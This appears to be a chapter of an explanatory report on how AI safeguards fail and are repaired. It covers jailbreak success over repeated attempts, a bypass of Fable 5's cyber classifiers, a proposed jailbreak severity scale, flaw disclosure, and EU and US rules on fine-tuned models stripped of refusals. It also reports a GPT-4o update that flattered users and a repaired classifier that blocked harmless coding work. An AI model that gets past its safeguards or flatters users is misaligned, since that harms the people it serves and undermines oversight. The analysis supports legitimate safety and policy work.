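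Newer models resist some known attacks better. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to find prompts that made other models violate their instructions, then used those prompts to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. One technique succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. As TechRepublic points out, these are OpenAI's own tests and need independent confirmation. They also measure an attack that OpenAI already knew about, and training should help most against known attacks.

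### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. As in the earlier examples of repeated attempts, if each one succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update*, an interim publication of the International AI Safety Report, that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about a 6.7 per cent chance of success (from 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5), and 100 attempts have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success.

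People sometimes attribute the 50 per cent figure to the 2026 edition of the full report, which contains a similar chart but describes the success rate in its discussion only as "relatively high". The figure covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, so it does not cover the newest ones. It also uses a broad definition of prompt injection, which Bengio and colleagues describe as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. In one example from the study behind their chart, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the attacker is the user, who persuades an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

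The assumption of independence can be checked against results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which testers attacked a model 1, 10 and 100 times. The Decoder reports these results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Treating attempts as independent is a fair approximation at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 37 per cent of targets resist every attempt, and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5 per cent chance of success. The success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would then be 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent, almost exactly as measured. This shows why repeated failure is informative, since a target that has withstood 50 attempts is more likely to be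 one of the hard ones. It does not prove that any target is unbreakable, because better attacks might succeed.

A 50 per cent success rate within ten attempts does not determine the rate within 100. If attacks succeeded against half the targets on the first attempt and never succeeded against the other half, the rate would still be 50 per cent after 100 attempts.

Attempts can also fail to be independent in a way that helps attackers, because people learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by one point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 43 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent if the chance per attempt stays at 1 per cent. Attackers also learn from one another. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks transfer to other models, so someone's first attempt on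 a new model may already have worked elsewhere. Attackers can also adapt during a long conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the network and security company Cisco, found that leading closed models ranked in a different order when testers used several messages instead of one.

In an earlier Gray Swan competition, run with the UK Institute, attacks on the most resistant model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in only 1.47 per cent of chats. But by persisting and learning from one another, participants repeatedly got every model to produce every harmful behaviour in the contest.

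Providers can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. If p is 6.7 per cent, attempts are independent and the provider bans an account after three attempts, an attacker with one account succeeds about 19 per cent of the time. With ten accounts the figure is 87.5 per cent, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. Bans don't stop someone who hides instructions in web pages or emails, because that attacker needs no account with the provider. The attacker can publish 100 versions of a page and wait for agents to read them.

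Few developers publish the figures needed to estimate this risk. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* (2026) compared the safety documents of four companies and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The headline figure is for Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a web browser without its additional safeguards. A customer choosing a browser agent needs the rate with those safeguards running, for as many attempts as an attacker could make.

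## Weaknesses found after release and their repair

A safety claim can turn out to be false even if the model hasn't changed. A discovered weakness is a fault that was present at release but found later. Suppose the developer of Tern, the hypothetical assistant, says its classifiers stop 99.9 per cent of requests for ransomware. A researcher then writes the requests in Welsh and finds that the classifiers stop only 60 per cent. The claim was false for Welsh from release, and the developer can either restrict the claim to English or repair the classifiers.

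A repair usually starts with a report from whoever found the fault. The developer then has to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is (security engineers call this triage), make a change, and test that the change has removed the weakness without breaking anything else. In June 2026 Anthropic went through all these steps in under three weeks, with its newest model switched off and the US government involved throughout.

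### The bypass of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (faults that let an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public, with stronger safeguards to prevent people from using the dangerous abilities. Anthropic could not claim that Fable 5 was unable to help with cyberattacks, so it relied mainly on the claim "It would be blocked".

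Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company says it warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate any jailbreaks.

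Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a narrow weakness almost immediately. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House two days after the release, according to a Politico report relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson quoted in Ma (2026), *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

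Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was limited and specific. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export-control law, which restricts what companies may send or disclose to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model.

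The two sides describe these hours differently. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and a source familiar with its position said the company had 90 minutes to remove the model.

### What the bypass showed

The Amazon technique was a series of prompts that, according to Anthropic, led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who read the Amazon paper after Anthropic showed it to her. She said the researchers had tested publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and programs in which they had planted faults. The paper discussed no new vulnerabilities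 in real software.

Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

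This is good evidence that the Amazon paper itself contained nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique. If the test cases were easy, strong and weak models would do equally well on them, so the comparison would not show how much more Fable 5 could achieve on hard ones. A better test would use the same prompts on software whose faults the weaker models cannot find. Anthropic's conclusion would be much better supported if the classifiers stopped Fable 5 in that test, or if Fable 5 failed to find those faults too. Anthropic's account of the redeployment includes no such test.

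Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the technique was a jailbreak. She called it "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said defenders need the model to do this work. But she also said the researchers were trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic agrees that they succeeded. That makes it a jailbreak by the usual definition, though perhaps a harmless one. The disagreement is about whether the safeguard should have blocked this work.

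The government said little in public about what it feared. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) refers to "undisclosed risks" that Anthropic and officials addressed together. The Financial Express cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak, although it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a different worry, that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China. The order may therefore have been based on more than the Amazon paper, and outsiders cannot judge whether it was proportionate to what officials knew.

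Export controls regulate the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A hosted model's weights stay in the United States while people around the world send it requests, so it is unclear what the developer exports. In the Mythos case, a rule about foreigners also cut off every American user, including people using the model to defend their own systems.

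### The new classifier

Anthropic repaired the weakness by training an improved classifier on the behaviour Amazon had described. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

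Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted its order, but the public knows of this judgement only through Anthropic.

On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

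The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, not to all attempts to misuse Fable 5, and an attacker who knows about the repair will try something else. An independent test of the repair would therefore have to include variations that Anthropic did not use in training, and report how many of those got through.

### The price of catching more

The repair also made the model less useful. Moussouris had predicted this, saying nobody could stop the technique "without making the models less effective at finding bugs". Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. After the model returned, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that it would not answer basic biology questions.

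Harmful requests are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a provider receives N requests, of which a share π is harmful. Its classifier catches a share c of the harmful requests and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. It then stops cπN harmful requests and f(1 − π)N harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)).

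If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in 200 is harmful, so if a provider banned every user with a flagged request, almost all the users it banned would be honest customers.

To judge a repair, the provider has to compare the new classifier with the old one. Suppose the old one caught 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, and the new one stops four more harmful requests but also about 15,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 3,750 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one. This may be worth it if answering one of those harmful requests could lead to a hospital being shut down, but it plainly isn't if the request was for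 something any search engine can find.

The average false-alarm rate also understates the effect on some users. If one request in ten concerns programming and all the false alarms fall on those requests, the classifier stops one in five harmless programming requests. The stopped requests go to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But this does not help a defender who wanted Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 had missed a fault.

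In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals develop exploits every day. It generally allows harmless work such as debugging. The fourth category, low-risk uses, includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, as a safety margin against mistakes in the more dangerous categories.

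Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find counts as high-risk, but such uses are hard to separate from low-risk ones. A request to check a program for faults may look the same whether the program contains a simple mistake or one that only a leading expert would notice. A classifier that sees only the request cannot always distinguish the two cases, so it has to block many harmless searches to be sure of stopping the dangerous ones. Better information about the user would help more than better analysis of the request's wording. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk uses until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

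### Grading a jailbreak

The government stopped a model with hundreds of millions of potential users over a finding that Anthropic described as minor. Developers and governments had no agreed scale for judging how serious the finding was. As a first step, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three classes by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and the most serious class is the universal jailbreak. Anthropic places every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor class.

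With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic then started drafting a more detailed scale based on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak considerably speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works only on narrow targets | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
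| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already widely known |

The scores add up to a level on a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and records CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Graders cannot lower the final level, but they can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown fault in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible.

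The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools exist at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe fault in widely used logging software. The fault became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the fault.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon technique also provided no capability gain and belongs at CJS-0. A government that accepted the scale and those tests would have had little reason to act. But whoever chooses the test cases has a large influence on the grade, and the scale cannot show whether easy examples understated what the technique could do.

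The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software faults from 0 to 10. The CVSS base score reflects properties of the fault itself, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much damage that would do. Log4Shell still has the maximum base score of 10, even though scanners now find it easily, because an unrepaired system remains just as exposed. A jailbreak score, by contrast, falls when other models become as capable. This suits measuring what one model adds, but it can hide a gradual rise in danger over many releases, as can measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models.

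The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version as of early October 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and want other developers to help extend it to cover other catastrophic risks as well as cybersecurity.

No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public either, though universal jailbreaks have been found in other leading models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

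### Reporting a flaw

The absence of public reports is informative only if people who find jailbreaks are free to publish them. In software, researchers and companies argued for years over when faults could be published before they reached a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells only the company at first and gives it a limited period, often a few months, to prepare a repair. The finder may then publish, so no single company can keep a fault secret indefinitely. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has taken in reports, passed them to every affected company and helped to arrange the timing.

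Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a much less developed system for AI. Among leading developers, they say, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security faults. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google's buttons for flagging a bad answer don't let users describe the method that produced it.

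To join the existing programmes for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already repaired, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the other companies. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that outsiders can't see, and they have a reason to grade them low because they advertise how well their models withstand attack.

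After the export ban, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The absence of published universal cyber jailbreaks is therefore stronger evidence that none have been found than the absence of published biological ones, which researchers might have reported under an agreement that forbids disclosing them.

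Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a professional interest in wider outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. But their factual claims about the programmes mostly concern published rules, which anyone can check.

Researchers also risk being banned or sued by the company, because showing that a safeguard fails usually requires making the model produce something its terms of use forbid. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed extending safe harbours to AI. It also called for standard flaw reports and a shared system that sends each report to every company it concerns.

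Part of this system now exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI directly to CERT/CC. It can help only if developers respond to the reports. One reason they might not, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, is that a written record of a known fault could later help someone who sues the company for negligence.

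The Fable 5 case may also have made developers less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government, according to Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, because Anthropic's openness about Mythos seemed to have backfired. Anthropic, however, has promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and rapid notice of significant jailbreaks. It made these promises while trying to repair its relations with the government, so whether its competitors voluntarily do the same will be a better test of Murphy's prediction.

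### How far a repair reaches

A software company can often find and correct the lines of code that cause a fault. The repair works against every attack that depended on those lines, but only on computers whose owners install it. With a hosted model, the provider changes the system once and every user gets the repair immediately.

It is hard to know what a repair covers. A jailbreak usually isn't caused by a faulty line of code, and a classifier trained on examples of one jailbreak may not recognise the next variation. Anthropic acknowledges that software faults are generally easier to find and repair. Google has said that fixing problems of this kind takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both views may be right, because blocking a known class is a smaller task than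 making a model resistant to classes nobody has thought of yet.

A repair also protects only one company's service. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and its finder tells only one company, the other three stay exposed, and the repair may draw attackers' attention to them. Companies also can't repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### A fault that arrived with an update

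Every repair changes the model, and a change meant to improve a model can introduce a fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

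OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was particularly unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and most people enjoy being flattered.

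OpenAI could undo the damage by restoring the version from before the update. Anthropic could not do this with Fable 5, because the gap that Amazon found had been there since the first day. Anthropic had to build a repair while its customers waited.

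## Who answers for a modified model

OpenAI had altered GPT-4o itself, so it was clearly responsible for withdrawing the update. Responsibility is harder to assign when somebody else makes the change. A bank might fine-tune Tern, the hypothetical assistant, and find that the new version gives customers dangerous advice. Or someone might strip the refusals from an open-weight model and post it on Hugging Face, where another person downloads it and uses it in a crime. The criminal is liable under ordinary criminal law, whichever model they used. The law is much less settled on the responsibilities of the developer, the modifier and the host.

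### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the modification must be before the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply this threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

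Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shows how high this threshold is. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so the compute is

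C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. With 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone fine-tunes all the weights on 500 examples of 300 tokens each. That is 150,000 tokens and about 7.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, some 33 million times below the threshold.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback threshold. For most models, this is a third of 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose, and for models with systemic risk it is a third of 10²⁵. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a draft from April 2025 had a much lower threshold of around 3 × 10²¹.

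| Llama 3.1 8B | Operations | Equivalent training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |
| Threshold of one third | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | About 700 billion |
| Threshold in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10²¹ | About 60 billion |
| Fine-tuning on 500 short examples | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 150,000 |

Even the draft threshold was more than 400,000 times the compute this fine-tuning run needs. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on 10 to 13 examples was often enough to remove most of a model's refusals, so no plausible compute threshold would catch people who only remove refusals this way.

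### Why the Commission counts compute

The Commission wanted a test simple enough for the many companies that have to check whether the rules apply to them. It chose compute, which combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate. The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed threshold would have been harder on people who modify large models.

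The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It also accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says the criterion is mainly forward-looking.

The obvious objection is that compute measures the effort put into a modification, not how much it changed the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, concludes that researchers would have to establish the link between compute and behaviour by experiment. The study also notes that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. So the same amount of compute can have very different effects, depending on what the modifier is trying to do.

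They would prefer to measure behaviour directly. In their main proposal, testers score the original model and the altered one on several broad capabilities and add up the differences:

d = Σᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|.

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level on capability i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. If d exceeds a limit that policymakers choose, the altered model counts as a new model.

This measure would probably miss the loss of refusals too. Lermen and colleagues removed almost all of Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals with hardly any change in its general abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest measuring propensities as well, but leave the details to future work. For stripped models, a simple propensity measure would compare the share of harmful requests that each model refuses.

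The Commission's other argument for the threshold is stronger. It says that after such a large modification, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". On this reading, the threshold keeps the developer responsible for predictable changes and makes the modifier responsible for unpredictable ones. A developer can easily foresee, for example, that somebody will strip the refusals from an open-weight model, since altered copies now appear within days. The principle is sensible, but compute is only a rough guide to whether a change is predictable. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, and the fine-tuning that causes it uses a tiny fraction of the original compute.

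### What a modifier would owe

Crossing the threshold brings only a few duties. The new provider must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the provider releases the model free of charge under a genuinely open licence, only the copyright policy and the data summary are required.

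None of this involves checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 8B used about a fourteenth of that. Someone who removed its refusals and then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens would have to publish a summary of that training data but would not normally have to test the model's safety.

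Below the threshold, lawyers have to infer who is responsible. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider. It identifies an exception for a modifier that markets the altered model under its own name or trademark. Under that exception, the company that sells access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3 might become a provider if it offered the service in the EU, however little compute it had used. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A court may have to decide which reading is right.

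With hosted fine-tuning, it isn't always clear who modified the model. The European Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor. When the bank tunes Tern through the developer's service, the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer might therefore count as having modified its own model, even though the bank chose the examples. The Commission would decide this case by case.

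The Act has a separate route for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that decides who gets a loan. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a company that modifies such a system can take over the provider's duties. The amount of compute used doesn't matter. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's intended purpose. Once those rules apply, the bank could therefore take on heavy duties by having Tern assess loan applications, even without training it. This route does little about a stripped chatbot on Hugging Face, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to depart from.

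### Duties after release

The Commission treats all the versions a provider makes from one large pre-training run as a single model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would therefore fall under the provider's existing duties, including keeping the documentation current, and would not create a new set. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

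The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet these duties, and its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. After release, companies that sign must run lighter evaluations, keep improving their safeguards, monitor the model on the market, and track and report incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must protect the model from theft until they publish or retire it.

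Most of these duties assume that the developer can see how people use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a European think tank, explains that the code allows for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models. The code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on the model.

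The code also calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks well enough for how the developer releases the model. No defence that Hossain and colleagues tested could protect an open-weight model's refusals this well while keeping the model useful. A developer that took the requirement seriously would have to show that the model is not dangerous even without refusals, or keep the weights private, because more refusal training would not be enough.

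The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects these to continue and intends to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

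### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, which fines under the AI Act do not give them. It treats software as a product and will cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available to others counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

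These conditions do not mention compute, and the Commission says its guidelines on the AI Act do not apply to liability law. A company that removed a model's refusals in ten minutes and sold the result could therefore avoid a provider's duties but still have to compensate people as a manufacturer.

To end this mismatch, Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a modifier should become a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the Directive at the same point. If that point were a third of the compute used to train the original model, almost no modifier would be liable, so they combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk.

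The condition about foresight could leave a careful developer worse off than one that never considered fine-tuning. If a developer's risk assessment foresees a modification, that modification may not count as substantial, and liability could stay with the developer. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss on the assumption that people would remove its refusals. Courts could avoid this result by distinguishing changes a developer planned for from those it merely predicted, but none has yet had to rule on the question.

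The rules on control matter most for hosted models. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect was within its control and came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update. A company that hosts Tern can change it at any time, so the company could not escape liability for a dangerous update by showing that the original version was safe.

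Control over an open-weight model is harder to judge. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control if it authorises a modification or can supply updates. An open licence allows everyone to modify the model, and the developer can publish corrected weights but cannot make users adopt them. A broad reading of control would make developers liable for many strangers' changes, while a narrow one would free them from that liability as soon as they published the weights. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which probably protects a hobbyist who posts a model with its safeguards removed but not a company that sells one.

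Such cases would often be decided by evidence of what caused the fault. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model and giving it the same inputs. If it behaves well, they consider it reasonable to blame the customisation. This test works when the model learned something false from a bank's bad data. It works less well for refusals, because an original that passes every test may still lose its refusals after training on a few harmless examples. In those cases the customer would always get the blame, even if the developer knew about this weakness and didn't warn anyone.

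### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Before releasing a new model of this size, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, the developer must publish a report on it. The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, so each company largely sets its own threshold.

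The law therefore covers developers' updates but hardly applies to outside modifiers. A bank that tunes a large model with a few thousand examples has not trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of that number, so the law covers neither the original nor its stripped copies. Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach closely.

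Congress has shown interest in altered models. In late April 2026, a research consortium backed by the Department of Homeland Security showed members of the House of Representatives models altered so that they don't refuse requests, WXXI News reports. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that the frightening part was "how readily available some of this content or software is". The demonstration placed no legal duty on anyone. When the federal government wanted to stop a released model in June, it used export-control law against Fable 5, a hosted model that Anthropic could switch off.

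### Licences and hosting rules

Developers can also restrict the use of open weights through a licence. Under the EU guidelines, a model loses its open-source exemptions if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get extra permission. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. But the European Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It also lets developers verify users before they download a model, provided the checks do not discriminate unfairly. A developer could therefore forbid weapons work and keep a record of who downloaded the weights without losing the exemptions.

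Licence terms are hard to enforce. A developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and take them to court, possibly in another country. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet people in China allegedly used its models for that purpose. Özcan and colleagues conclude that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms attached to them. A licence is more likely to influence an established company, which has a reputation and assets to protect.

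When a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the repository's owner, as the provider. The host therefore has fewer legal duties and decides what to remove largely by its own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Hugging Face nevertheless lists thousands of models labelled as having no refusals, so it evidently does not treat the removal of refusals as proof of a harmful purpose. A stricter rule would meet resistance from developers such as Weidmann, who told NPR he was working to keep his tool for removing refusals available even if hosts took the altered models down.

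### Where the duties should fall

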